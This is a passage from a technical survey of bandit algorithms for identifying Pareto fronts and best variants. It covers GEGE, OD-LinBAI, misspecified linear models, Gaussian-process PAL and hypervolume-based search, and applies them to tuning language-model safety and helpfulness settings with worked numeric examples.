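where x* stands for the features of the best variant. H_LB is at most 4h/Δ₍₁₎², where Δ₍₁₎ is the smallest gap. The reason is that the standard error of a difference is no larger than the sum of the two standard errors, so under a G-optimal design its variance is at most 4hσ²/N.

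The ideal design depends on the best variant and the gaps, which the tester does not know, but a G-optimal design depends only on the features. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound of order (h/Δ₍₁₎²) × log(K/δ) + h² on the number of evaluations needed with such a design. This bound grows only logarithmically with K, but it treats every variant as if it were as hard to rule out as the closest rival.

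*Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits with Linear Dimension Dependency* (Tao, Blanco and Zhou, 2018) improved on this with ALBA, an elimination algorithm. Up to logarithmic factors, ALBA needs a number of evaluations proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over only the h smallest gaps.

Even that can be wasteful. Fiez and colleagues note that if the h − 1 closest rivals all have identical features, the tester has to rule them out only once, but the sum counts them h − 1 times. Their algorithm, RAGE, chooses tests that best measure the differences between the remaining variants, as in the filter example. The number of evaluations it needs is within logarithmic factors of a lower bound they prove for every fixed-confidence method. In their simulations, RAGE needed far fewer evaluations than ALBA, which uses a G-optimal design.

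Yang and Tan work with a fixed budget. Their algorithm, OD-LinBAI, runs ⌈log₂h⌉ rounds of roughly equal length. Each round uses a G-optimal design for the remaining variants. The algorithm keeps the best ⌈h/2⌉ variants after the first round and about half of the remainder after each later round. If no variants share features, it is the same as Sequential Halving. With noise level σ, its chance of error is at most

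(4K/h + 3 log₂h) × exp(−m / (32σ² × H2,lin)),

where m is slightly less than T/⌈log₂h⌉ and H2,lin is the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎² for i from 2 to h. The ordinary H2 runs up to K instead and can be as much as K/h times larger.

The table compares these measures of difficulty in two cases, each with 100 variants and four features. In the first, the best and second-best variants have gaps of 0.04 and the other 98 have gaps of 0.24. In the second, all 100 gaps are 0.04.

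| Method | Setting | Measure of difficulty | Two small gaps | All gaps small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared features | fixed confidence | sum of 1/Δ² over all K gaps | 2,951 | 62,500 |
| Soare and colleagues | fixed confidence | h/Δ₍₁₎² | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Tao and colleagues | fixed confidence | sum of 1/Δ² over the h smallest gaps | 1,285 | 2,500 |
| Yang and Tan | fixed budget | H2,lin | 1,250 | 2,500 |

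These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can affect the number of evaluations more than the features do. When all gaps are small, OD-LinBAI's error bound falls to 5% at about 306,000 evaluations, compared with 3.4 million for Successive Rejects, which ignores features. When only two gaps are small, Successive Rejects has the better guarantee, reaching 5% at about 94,000 evaluations compared with 153,000 for OD-LinBAI. A developer gains most from a linear model when many variants are nearly as good as the best.

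Yang and Tan also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that does not know the difficulty in advance, there is a linear problem on which the error falls no faster than exp(−cT/(H1,lin × log₂h)), where c is a constant and H1,lin is the sum of 1/Δ² over the h smallest gaps. OD-LinBAI is therefore worst-case optimal, apart from constants in the exponent.

Less is known about easier cases. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that no fixed-budget lower bound for this problem yet accounts for the particular set of variants. A developer with a regular grid of settings therefore cannot tell how far OD-LinBAI is from the best possible method for that grid. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that, for linear problems among others, the task is harder with a fixed budget than with fixed confidence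 by no more than logarithmic factors.

### GEGE: finding the whole front within a fixed budget

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*, combined this approach with their earlier EGE algorithm. The result, G-optimal Empirical Gap Elimination (GEGE), finds a Pareto front instead of a single best variant. With a fixed budget, it divides the evaluations equally among ⌈log₂h⌉ rounds. In round r it takes these steps:

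1. Find a G-optimal design for the remaining variants and round it to whole numbers of evaluations.
2. Run those evaluations and estimate the weights for every score by least squares, using only this round's results.
3. Predict all scores of every remaining variant, including those it did not test, and compute the apparent front and the gaps as in EGE.
4. Keep the ⌈h/2ʳ⌉ variants with the smallest gaps. Declare each of the others to be on the front or dominated, according to step 3.

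GEGE treats ties and the last remaining variant as EGE does. The main text also repeats the misprint in EGE's gap formula.

GEGE ignores results from earlier rounds because the simple variance formula holds only if the tester chooses all the tests before seeing any of their results. If each test can depend on the results so far, the standard margin of error grows by a factor of about √h, as Soare and colleagues explain. GEGE avoids this increase by fixing the design at the start of each round and using only that round's results.

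For the developer's 200 variants and a budget of 4,000, GEGE runs two rounds of 2,000 evaluations. After the first round, it keeps two variants for the second and makes a final decision about the other 198, most of which it has never tested. EGE-SH would still have 100 variants left at that point. GEGE can decide this early only because it relies completely on the linear model. If the model is wrong about one of those 198 variants, no later test can correct the mistake.

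A single error can also affect many variants at once. In the invented example, going from the least safety data to the most lowers helpfulness by 0.04, and the first round estimates this effect with a standard error of about 0.022. The estimate will therefore have the wrong sign in up to 4% of runs. In those runs, more safety data will seem to improve both scores, and GEGE will wrongly exclude all four front variants that use less of it.

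The second round can be inefficient. Suppose the two survivors differ by one step in filter threshold. The first round has already estimated the difference between them with a standard error of 0.003, because it tested both ends of the filter's range. GEGE discards that estimate and tests each survivor 1,000 times, which gives a standard error of 0.022. A developer who trusts the linear model would do better to keep the first estimate, but one who doubts it might prefer the direct comparison.

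### Why only the h smallest gaps count

Kone and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, for budgets of at least 45h × log₂h, GEGE returns the wrong front with probability at most

2q(K + h + ⌈log₂h⌉) × exp(−T / (1200σ² × ⌈log₂h⌉ × H2,lin)),

where q is the number of scores. H2,lin is now the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎² for i from 1 to h, using the gaps for the Pareto front.

In the first round, the worst-case variance after N evaluations is hσ²/N, however many variants there are. GEGE then settles all but about h/2 variants, so its estimates must be accurate enough for the hardest variant it settles, whose gap Δ is roughly the (h/2)th smallest. This takes a number of evaluations proportional to h/Δ². Variants with larger gaps need less accuracy, so they require no extra evaluations.

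In the second round, at most about h/2 variants remain. Their features span at most h/2 dimensions, so h/2 replaces h in the variance, and the relevant gap is roughly the (h/4)th smallest. The number of evaluations each round needs is therefore proportional to i/Δ₍ᵢ₎² for some i no larger than h, apart from a factor of two. K adds only a logarithmic term to the required budget, because more variants mean more chances of an error.

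If all 200 gaps were 0.04 and 20 variants were on the front, GEGE's bound would fall to 5% at about 15 million evaluations and EGE-SH's at about 1.1 billion. Both budgets are impractical, but GEGE's is about 70 times smaller. GEGE's constant is large mainly for the same reason as EGE's, but allowing for rounding the design to whole numbers also triples the budget.

Theorem 2 gives the matching lower bound. For any algorithm, among the linear problems with H2,lin no larger than H, there is one on which the chance of error is at least

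(1/4) × exp(−2T / (σ²H)).

To prove this, Kone and colleagues give each of h variants its own feature and set the remaining variants' features to 0. The remaining variants then score exactly 0, and testing them is no use. This leaves an ordinary problem with h unrelated variants, to which their earlier lower bound for EGE applies. GEGE is therefore optimal in the worst case up to constants and a factor of log₂h. But a grid of settings is very different from this worst case, and another algorithm might do much better on it.

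### GEGE with fixed confidence

In the fixed-confidence version, GEGE runs until at most one variant remains unclassified. Round r has a target precision εᵣ = 1/2^(r+1), which is 1/4 in the first round and 1/8 in the second. GEGE runs enough evaluations to estimate every score to within εᵣ/4 with high probability. It then accepts apparent front variants with estimated gaps of at least εᵣ and rejects apparently dominated variants with estimated gaps of at least εᵣ/2. Because εᵣ halves each round, each round needs about four times as many evaluations as the last, unless the remaining variants span fewer dimensions.

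By Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, GEGE finds the exact front in at most ⌈log₂(1/Δ₍₁₎)⌉ rounds, using a number of evaluations no larger than

log₂(2/Δ₍₁₎) + a constant × the sum over i = 2, …, h of (σ²/Δ₍ᵢ₎²) × log((Kq/δ) × log₂(2/Δ₍ᵢ₎)).

If the smallest gap is 0.04, five rounds are enough, which would suit a developer who has to send each batch to human graders. But the constant is in the thousands, and for the 200 variants with δ = 5%, the first round alone takes about 7,900 evaluations.

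Theorem 4 shows that for any K, q and h, there are linear problems on which every algorithm with error risk δ needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to H1,lin × log(1/δ). The proof again uses variants whose features are all 0.

Earlier methods for linear fronts had weaker guarantees. One by Zuluaga and colleagues (2016) needs on the order of h²/Δ₍₁₎² evaluations, and PFIwR, which also limits losses during testing, needs on the order of h/Δ₍₁₎². According to Kone and colleagues, both methods spread their evaluations uniformly instead of using an optimal design.

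The developer can also save evaluations by accepting an approximate answer. If GEGE stops once εᵣ is no larger than ε/4, it returns the whole front plus possibly some variants within ε of it. In the bound, every gap smaller than ε/2 then counts as ε/2. This saving matters for a fine grid of settings, where neighboring variants may have almost identical scores and the developer would hardly care which of them the algorithm returns.

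### Tests on chips, buildings and prompts

Kone and colleagues ran each algorithm 500 times in simulations. In artificial problems with eight features and two scores, they increased the number of variants while keeping the eight smallest gaps the same. With a fixed budget, GEGE's error rate barely rose, while those of EGE-SH and EGE-SR rose much faster. Theorem 1 predicts this result, but the scores were constructed to be linear in the features.

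The next test used 259 designs for a Network-on-Chip, the system that carries data between parts of a computer chip. Four features described each design, and the two scores were energy consumption and running time. GEGE's error rate was up to 50 percentage points lower than EGE-SH's. GEGE could also run on smaller budgets, since EGE-SH needs about 2,000 evaluations to test every design in its first round. In the fixed-confidence setting, GEGE used far fewer evaluations than APE, which ignores features, and PAL, which uses them in a different statistical model.

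GEGE also did much better than its competitors on data about the heating and cooling needs of 768 simulated buildings, with eight features and only three buildings on the front. The chip and building tests are closer to a developer's problem, but they may still favor GEGE. Kone and colleagues describe preparing such data either by using the original scores or by replacing them with the predictions of a fitted linear model, which makes the linear assumption true. They do not say which they used for the chips or the buildings.

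System prompts are harder to describe with a few numbers. In *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text. They then reduced this to a shorter list of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most. Their general method, GENPSI, includes GEGE as a special case, but in their experiments they replaced the linear model with a small neural network.

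Li and colleagues looked for the prompts that gave the best trade-offs between quality and brevity in news summaries. They measured success by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the chosen prompts match or beat. With 100 prompts and an average of three evaluations per prompt, the neural network version of EGE scored 0.163 and ordinary EGE scored 0.150. When the average rose to ten, ordinary EGE scored slightly higher, at 0.175 against 0.172. With 50 prompts, ordinary EGE scored higher at every budget.

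Shared features therefore seem to help most when there are many prompts and few evaluations of each, which fits the theory. But the evidence is weak because the two versions also used different elimination schedules, and neither score measured safety.

### When there are few variants

A linear model would hardly help with the six variants A to F of the running example, even if four features described them perfectly. With 300 evaluations, the worst-case standard error would be 0.058, compared with 0.071 when each variant gets 50 evaluations of its own. H2 would fall only from 1,389 to 1,250, because the four smallest gaps alone make the problem nearly as hard as all six do. GEGE's error bound would reach 5% at about 5.2 million evaluations, twice as many as for EGE-SH, because the bound's larger constant outweighs the small reduction in difficulty.

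A simulated run leads to the same conclusion. With T = 3,000 and estimates equal to the true means, GEGE settles C, D, E and F after 1,500 evaluations, with a standard error of at most 0.026, then tests A and B 750 times each. EGE-SR settles E, D and C with standard errors between 0.022 and 0.029 and tests A and B 768 times each, without a linear model.

With more variants, the possible saving depends on how many features are needed to describe them. A choice among n unordered options takes n − 1 features, each equal to 1 for one option and 0 for the others, with the remaining option as the baseline. Plaut's experiment had 160 configurations, not counting random seeds, whose effects no feature can predict. Describing these configurations takes 11 features: a constant, three for the four models, four for the five training sequences, and one each for the drift limit, the adapter size and the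 grading model. K/h is then about 15. But this assumes that each training sequence has the same effect on every model. If the effects differ, the developer must add 12 features, and K/h falls to about 7.

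## What if the scores are not linear in the settings?

GEGE saves many evaluations by treating each score as an exact weighted sum of the settings, but real success rates probably are not. A rate cannot rise above 1, so each extra precaution tends to add less than the one before. Suppose a strict prompt and a strict filter each halve the number of unsafe answers. If 20% of answers are unsafe at first, the prompt cuts that rate by 10 percentage points, and adding the filter cuts it by only 5 more.

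A setting's effect can also depend on the other settings. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, put a filter around the model Mistral-7B-Instruct and sent it 50 requests for malware. The filter lowered the share of harmful answers from 48% to 38%. With an extra safety instruction in the system prompt, the share was 50% without the filter and 52% with it. With only 50 requests, this difference in the filter's effect could easily be due to chance, which is why interactions are generally hard to detect.

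*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small change in the weight given to each of two merged models can produce qualitatively different behavior.

### An error that more evaluations do not remove

Take the developer with 200 variants again, and suppose that safety data and a strict prompt partly do the same job. The true formula is now

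safety = 0.60 + 0.14 × data + 0.12 × prompt + 0.10 × filter − 0.06 × data × prompt.

The developer does not know about the last term and, as before, tests four variants and fits a linear formula. The table shows the formula's predictions after enough evaluations to eliminate random error.

| Settings at 1 (the rest at 0) | Tested? | True safety | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| data, prompt, filter | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
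| data | yes | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| prompt | yes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| filter | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| data, prompt | no | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| data, filter | no | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| prompt, filter | no | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| none | no | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The data-and-filter variant is safer than the data-and-prompt variant by 0.04. If helpfulness is still linear, it is also more helpful (0.76 against 0.70), so it dominates the other. But the linear formula reverses their order on safety, so neither appears to dominate. Extra evaluations make the developer more certain of the wrong order, so the chance of getting the order right falls from about 24% with 2,000 evaluations to about 1.4% with 20,000.

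The misfit, ε, is the largest error that the best possible linear formula makes on any variant, here only 0.015. The developer's formula is off by 2ε, or 0.03, on the untested variants in the table, so a comparison between two of them can be off by 4ε, or 0.06. Testing the two variants directly would still settle their order, which predictions from the shared formula can never do.

### Bandit theory with a misfit

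Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, work out how large such errors can get. They choose a nearly G-optimal design and fit the weights by least squares. If every tested average is within β of its true mean, every prediction is within

ε + (ε + β)√(2h)

of the truth, where h is again the number of features. More evaluations shrink β but leave ε(1 + √(2h)). With an exactly G-optimal design, √h replaces √(2h), so the limit in the example is 3ε, or 0.045. The actual error was 0.03.

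Could a better method get within about ε of the best variant? Lattimore and colleagues show that this can be very expensive, even if evaluations have no noise at all. For some sets of features, finding a variant within δ of the best takes at least

(1/2) × exp( ((h − 1)/8) × (ε/δ)² )

evaluations on average. With 100 features and δ = 1.1ε, that means testing nearly 14,000 variants. With four features the bound is less than 1, so it tells the developer nothing. The result is a warning mainly for people who describe prompts by long embeddings.

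A formula can also predict well on average but be badly wrong about one variant. Lattimore and colleagues point out that when the tested variants are a random sample, the average squared error has no factor of h multiplying ε². But a search picks the variants that look best, and those may look good because of the formula's errors.

Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, study how to find the m best variants on one score. They write each true mean as a linear function of the variant's features plus a deviation of at most ε, and prove that the tester must know a value for ε in advance. An algorithm that guarantees a correct answer for every deviation up to ε cannot finish faster when the true means are exactly linear. Once ε passes some finite value, the features no longer reduce the minimum number of evaluations.

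The MISLID algorithm estimates a linear part and deviations from it of at most ε. It stops when the evidence passes the lower of two thresholds, one based on the linear model and one that does not use the features. The linear threshold includes a term of about 8ε²t after t evaluations, so with a small ε it is lower for a long time, but eventually the other threshold becomes lower.

In the experiments, how well an ordinary linear method worked depended on the ratio of misfit to gap. In a drug-repurposing problem with ten arms, the misfit was about 0.02 and the gap between the chosen and rejected arms was about 0.06. MISLID and the linear method both needed about a tenth as many evaluations as a method without features. When Réda and colleagues gave one arm in an artificial problem a deviation of 5, with a gap of 0.28, the linear method returned the wrong set in 96% of runs. In a music-recommendation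 problem, the misfit was 0.206 and the gap was 0.022. The linear method's guarantee no longer held, and the method without features was correct but slow.

These results are for fixed confidence and a single score. *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (2021) gives a fixed-budget guarantee that allows for scores that are not exactly linear in the settings, but only for finding one nearly best variant, not a whole front.

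### Detecting the misfit

A developer can look for an interaction by testing all eight combinations of extreme settings, not just four. If the formula is linear, more data should raise safety by the same amount under the strict prompt as under the lenient one. In the example, the two gains differ by 0.06. With noise of σ = 1/2, it takes about 4,400 evaluations to shrink the standard error to half that difference. It takes about 17,800 if the developer spreads the tests evenly over all 200 variants, because tests at intermediate settings give less information about the interaction. With a budget of 2,000, the developer would therefore probably miss an interaction large enough to reverse a comparison.

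Réda and colleagues estimated ε as the largest difference between the linear predictions and the average rewards in an existing data set. This works poorly when each average is noisy. With 200 variants and 10 evaluations of each, the largest difference would typically be 0.3 or more even if the scores were perfectly linear. Results from an earlier model release might give a better estimate, if the developer is willing to assume the new model behaves similarly.

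A known misfit is often easy to reduce. The developer can add data × prompt as a fifth feature, which takes a few more evaluations. For rates that flatten near 0 or 1, it helps to model the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p. In the halving example, the log-odds of an unsafe answer fall by 0.81 when the prompt is added and by 0.75 when the filter is added, so the two effects are almost equal on this scale. Abrupt changes are harder to model because no simple formula will predict where they occur.

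### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* replaces the linear formula with a weaker assumption, that variants with similar settings have similar scores. The developer chooses a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed covariance between the scores at settings x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where s is how much scores vary overall and ℓ is how far apart settings must be before their scores become largely unrelated. If y lists the observed scores minus the prior mean m, K is the matrix of covariances between the tested settings, k(x) lists their covariances with x, and I is the identity matrix, the prediction at x has

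mean m + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Suppose the developer expects safety to be 0.80, give or take 0.10, and sets ℓ to 0.3. The developer tests filter setting 0 with 100 evaluations and gets an average of 0.90.

| Filter setting | Predicted safety | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.100 |

With a Gaussian process, a test informs predictions for nearby settings and has almost no effect on predictions for distant ones. Under a linear formula, a test at one end of the range affects predictions at the other end just as strongly. A Gaussian process also makes predictions for every value of a continuous setting, such as a merge weight, so the developer need not choose a grid in advance. *Bayesian optimization* uses such predictions to decide what to test next.

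The kernel can be wrong too. If a filter refuses everything once its threshold is set above 0.62, a smooth kernel will predict a gradual change, with too little uncertainty on either side of the jump. The standard formulas also assume normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere, which is not true of pass-or-fail scores.

### PAL and its information-gain bound

Zuluaga and colleagues (2013) used Gaussian processes to find a Pareto front in an algorithm called PAL, for Pareto Active Learning. Their later version, ε-PAL (2016), works with a tolerance that the tester chooses, also written ε but unrelated to the misfit. Both follow roughly these steps:

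1. Predict every score of every variant. Around each variant's predictions, draw a box that reaches √βₜ standard deviations in each direction, and keep only the part that overlaps with its earlier boxes.
2. Discard a variant if its best plausible scores are no better, within the tolerance, than another variant's worst plausible scores.
3. Accept a variant if no other variant could plausibly beat it on every score by more than the tolerance.
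4. Test the variant with the largest box among those not yet discarded, and repeat until every variant has a decision.

ε-PAL can also discard variants that an accepted one matches to within ε, so its answer may be a smaller set that approximates the front.

The bound on the number of evaluations depends on the *maximum information gain*, γ_T. This is the most that T noisy scores can reveal about the unknown function:

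γ_T = the largest value, over all choices of T tests, of (1/2) × log det(I + K/σ²).

When the kernel makes scores strongly related, the first tests provide most of the available information, so γ_T grows slowly. If h is now the number of settings, γ_T grows like h × log T for a linear kernel and like (log T)^(h+1) for the smooth kernel above. Because h is in the exponent for the smooth kernel, Gaussian processes work poorly with many settings.

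The proof is short. If we scale the scores so that their prior variance is at most 1, the variances at the tested variants, each taken just before its test, add up to at most 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/σ²). The algorithm always tests the largest box, and boxes never grow, so the last box cannot be larger than the average one. With q scores, the diagonal of every remaining box is therefore at most

√( 8qβ_Tγ_T / (T × log(1 + 1/σ²)) ).

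Once the bound on the diagonal is small compared with the tolerance, the algorithm can decide about every variant. For the 200 variants, with a linear kernel on four features, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and an error risk of 5%, it is still about 0.075 after a million evaluations. As with EGE, the method works much better in practice than the bound suggests. The guarantee also assumes that the kernel and the noise level are correct, but in practice testers estimate both from the same data.

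### Choosing the next test by hypervolume

PAL tries to classify every variant, whereas most recent work on language models tries to find a set of variants with a large hypervolume. With a reference point of 0.5 on both scores, variants A, B and D of the running example have a hypervolume of 0.1244. Adding C increases it by (0.84 − 0.70) × (0.80 − 0.72) = 0.0112, but adding E does not change it because B dominates E.

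*Expected hypervolume improvement* is the average increase in hypervolume that a test would bring, given the current predictions. Suppose the developer has tested A, B and D and thinks one untested variant is equally likely to score (0.84, 0.80) or (0.78, 0.70). The increase would be 0.0112 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.0056. Another variant will almost certainly score (0.82, 0.74), for an increase of 0.0024. The rule picks the uncertain variant because it might be much better.

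This simple version treats the measured scores of A, B and D as exact. If a poor variant had a lucky result, the rule would see less to gain from testing anything similar. The noisy version, which Agarwal and colleagues use, averages over the uncertainty in the old scores as well as the new one:

a(x) = E[ HV(f(X) ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(f(X)) | results so far ],

where f(X) stands for the unknown true scores of the variants tested so far and HV for hypervolume. The rule looks only one test ahead, and it has no reason to spend evaluations on a close decision that would hardly change the area. In the running example, A adds only 0.004 to the hypervolume, so a developer who cares especially about the safest variant might find that the search neglects it.

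### Tests on language-model systems

None of the studies below bounds the chance of missing part of the front, and they treat noise very differently.

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, tuned systems that look up passages in a document before answering a question. They varied settings such as the language model, its temperature (how random its output is) and the length of the passages, and scored each configuration on cost, response time, safety and helpfulness. Each search tested 50 configurations, the first 20 spread evenly over the possible settings and the other 30 chosen by hypervolume improvement. They repeated this with five random seeds on a financial task and a medical one, and checked the results on separate questions.

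The version of the rule that models noise did better than the version that ignores it, and both did much better than random or evenly spread choices. This is good evidence for modeling the noise, since the search used only 30 questions for the financial task and 43 for the medical one. It is weaker evidence about the conflict between safety and helpfulness, because "safety" here meant that the retrieved passages supported the answer, and it often rose together with helpfulness. The trade-off was instead between these two scores and the system's cost and speed.

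For model merging, Agarwal and colleagues compared the noisy rule with random search on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, scoring instruction following, mathematics and, in half the comparisons, programming. After about 100 evaluations, the rule had a higher average hypervolume on held-out questions in 11 of 12 comparisons. With only one merge weight to choose, the two methods were almost equal on Qwen (0.0659 for the rule and 0.0664 for random search). In one search with six weights on Llama, the rule reached 0.0429 and random search reached 0.0055. Adaptive search therefore seems most useful when there are many settings, although the rule also had a few more evaluations than random search.

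Agarwal and colleagues used the same questions for every merge and removed randomness from the models' output. Repeating a test would give the same score, so the Gaussian process had little random noise to detect. But a score on a fixed set of questions can differ from the long-run rate, and a search can favor merges that happen to suit those questions. Their held-out questions guard against this.

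Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had no such check in *BAMBO*. They merged a "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B with a faster version to find trade-offs between reasoning accuracy and answer length. They grouped the layers into eight blocks, each with its own weight, then tested 8 merges followed by 20 rounds of 4. Of the nine merges on the combined front, eight came from BAMBO and one from an older method that uses a single weight for the whole model.

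BAMBO used the noiseless rule, even though one of its two benchmarks, AIME25, has only 30 problems. The older method's merge solved 27 of them and BAMBO's best solved 26, so a single problem could change which merges appear to be on the front. The paper's optimality proof covers how to group the layers, not the search for merges.

Abdulkadir's study is closer to a developer's safety problem. It combined four optional safety instructions with three filter modes into 48 configurations, and tested each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules) and 50 harmless requests. A search program called Optuna then tried 24 configurations on only 10 prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 150 prompts. The search found configurations about as good as the best of the 48, in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir reports about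 ten times fewer evaluations, but if we include the retests, the search used about five times fewer prompts (1,470 against 7,200).

Optuna minimized a single weighted sum of the two attack rates, response time and the share of harmless requests that got harmful answers. It did not model the noise, although 10 prompts give only a rough estimate of each rate. More seriously, the sum did not measure helpfulness, so it did not penalize refusals of harmless requests.

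The judge was also unreliable, because the same classifier served as filter and judge. In "mild" mode, the filter replaced every answer that scored at least 0.5 for harm with a standard refusal. The classifier still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successful, which suggests that its scores often depended on the user's prompt rather than the answer. The "strict" mode had a threshold of 0.8, so it blocked fewer answers than the mild mode.

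Gaussian processes rely on comparisons between settings, which are difficult to make when the variants are different programs. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searched over programs that write a language model's prompts, check its answers and decide when to call it again. A coding agent, Claude Code, proposed each new program after reading the earlier ones and their results. For each of seven kinds of task, the search made about 100 evaluations on 50 examples. It kept a new program only if that program improved a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and the number of tokens (pieces of text) used.

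On separate test examples, MoMHa scored 0.781 for safety, against 0.569 for a similar search that considered only accuracy and 0.747 for the best of the other methods. Its accuracy was 0.539, almost equal to the best competitor's 0.542, and it used less than a third of the tokens. These separate scores are a better guide than the paper's headline "joint score", which is accuracy times safety divided by the logarithm of the token count. One reported joint score, 0.82, would require fewer than three tokens per example under the printed formula.

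MoMHa had no statistical model and did not account for noise when comparing programs, so a program could replace a better one because of a few lucky answers. Its safety score averaged the refusal rate on unsafe requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones. A program that refuses 98% of unsafe requests and helps with 58% of harmless ones therefore gets the same score as one that refuses 58% and helps with 98%. A developer looking for the safety-helpfulness front would have to record the two rates separately.

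## Is the whole front needed, or only the best variant above a safety floor?

A developer who will release only one variant may not need the whole front. Bandit researchers have studied several smaller or looser targets, and some require far fewer evaluations than others. For each target, the table gives the right answer in the running example and roughly how many evaluations uniform allocation needs to reduce its error rate to 5%, using the same normal approximation as before.

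| Target | Right answer | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The exact front | A, B, C and D | 1,900 |
| The front with a tolerance of 0.10 | A, B, C and D, with or without E | 500 |
| The front among variants with safety of at least 0.81 | A, B and C | 2,700 |
| The most helpful variant with safety of at least 0.88 | B | 1,600 |
| The most helpful variant with safety of at least 0.90 | B | 3,000 |
| The highest value of 0.625 × safety + 0.375 × helpfulness | B | 6,600 |
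| The smallest worst shortfall from the best score on each measure | C | 20,000 |

Asking for a single variant can cost more than asking for all four.

### Weighted sums

Using a weighted sum, which researchers call *scalarization*, turns the search into a single-score problem, so a developer can use Successive Rejects or any similar method. But it can miss parts of the front, as Kaufmann and Richert (2023) point out in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*.

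Suppose the developer adds a variant G with safety 0.87 and helpfulness 0.75. G is on the front because it is more helpful than B and safer than C. Yet no weighting of safety and helpfulness gives G the highest sum, because B beats it whenever the weight on safety is above 0.375, and C beats it whenever that weight is below 0.625. G is still the best choice if the developer needs safety of at least 0.85.

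Faizal and Nair (2022), in *Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget*, object that there is usually no sound way to choose the weights. Nobody knows how the options will score before testing them, so the winner under the chosen weights may be unacceptable on one measure. With a weight of 0.25 on safety, for example, the winner is D, which answers 30% of harmful requests unsafely.

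Variants can also take many evaluations to compare by weighted sum. B is much more helpful than A and much safer than C, but in a weighted sum these advantages are partly cancelled by B's disadvantages. Whatever the weights, B never leads the runner-up by more than 0.02. However, choosing wrongly between near-ties does little harm if the weights express what the developer wants.

### Nearly the front, or only part of it

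A tolerance ε, as in the approximate version of GEGE, lets the answer include extra variants within ε of the front. In Kaufmann and Richert's fixed-confidence bound, every gap smaller than ε then counts as ε. With ε = 0.10, the sum of inverse squared gaps falls from 2,101 to 517. The tester no longer has to decide whether E is on the front, and can keep A without proving that it is safer than B.

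Under a looser target, the *cover*, the answer can omit a front variant if it includes another variant within a second tolerance of it on every score. Kaufmann and Richert tried this on random problems with five arms and two scores. It reduced the number of evaluations by up to 86%, and the answers still contained more than 90% of the front variants. Their theorem does not explain the saving, because its bound is no smaller than without the second tolerance.

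A cover is risky for safety scores close to 1. With a second tolerance of 0.05, the answer may leave out A because B's safety score is only 0.04 lower, even though A gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests and B to 8%. The developer would then lose the variant that gives half as many unsafe answers. A smaller tolerance for safety than for helpfulness would make sense. Kaufmann and Richert say that their algorithm could easily take a separate tolerance for each score, but the only saving they can prove depends on the smallest tolerance.

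The developer could also ask for any k members of the front. The number of evaluations needed then depends on how far each front variant is from being dominated. B and C are the clearest members, because another variant would need 0.08 more on one score to dominate either. For k of 1 or 2, every gap below 0.08 counts as 0.08, and the sum falls to about 799. For k = 3, it is about 1,406. In Kaufmann and Richert's random problems with two scores, finding one member took 811 evaluations on average, two took 39,530, and the whole front (with a tolerance of 0.005) took 150,844.

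The APE algorithm chooses its tests the same way regardless of k or the second tolerance. A tester can therefore track several targets in one run, and either stop when any of them is certain or continue towards a harder one.

For a fixed budget, Kone and colleagues adapted EGE-SR to this target as EGE-SR-k, which stops once it has accepted k variants. Its error bound replaces each front variant's gap with the k-th largest gap on the front, if that is larger. Dominated variants keep their own gaps, because the algorithm may have to remove them before it can safely accept anything. Stopping early can help a lot when almost every variant is on the front and a few are easy to recognize. In the running example, the bound does not improve, because H2 stays at 1,389.

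The developer also cannot choose which members of the front the algorithm returns. In the idealized run of EGE-SR with T = 3,000, the version with k = 1 would stop after 2,100 evaluations and return D, the least safe variant on the front. Returning any k members suits a vaccine trial that needs a few promising candidates for the next phase better than it suits a safety decision.

### A few variants for many scores

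Fronts grow with the number of scores. In Kaufmann and Richert's random problems with five arms, an average of 2.3 arms were on the front with two scores and 4.9 with eight. A developer who measures safety separately for many kinds of harm may find that almost every variant is on the front.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits*, look instead for a small set of L arms that together do well on every score. For each score, they take the best arm in the set and measure how far it falls short of the best arm overall. The loss of a set S is its worst weighted shortfall:

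Φ(S) = the largest value, over all scores d, of λ_d × (best θᵈ among all arms − best θᵈ among the arms in S),

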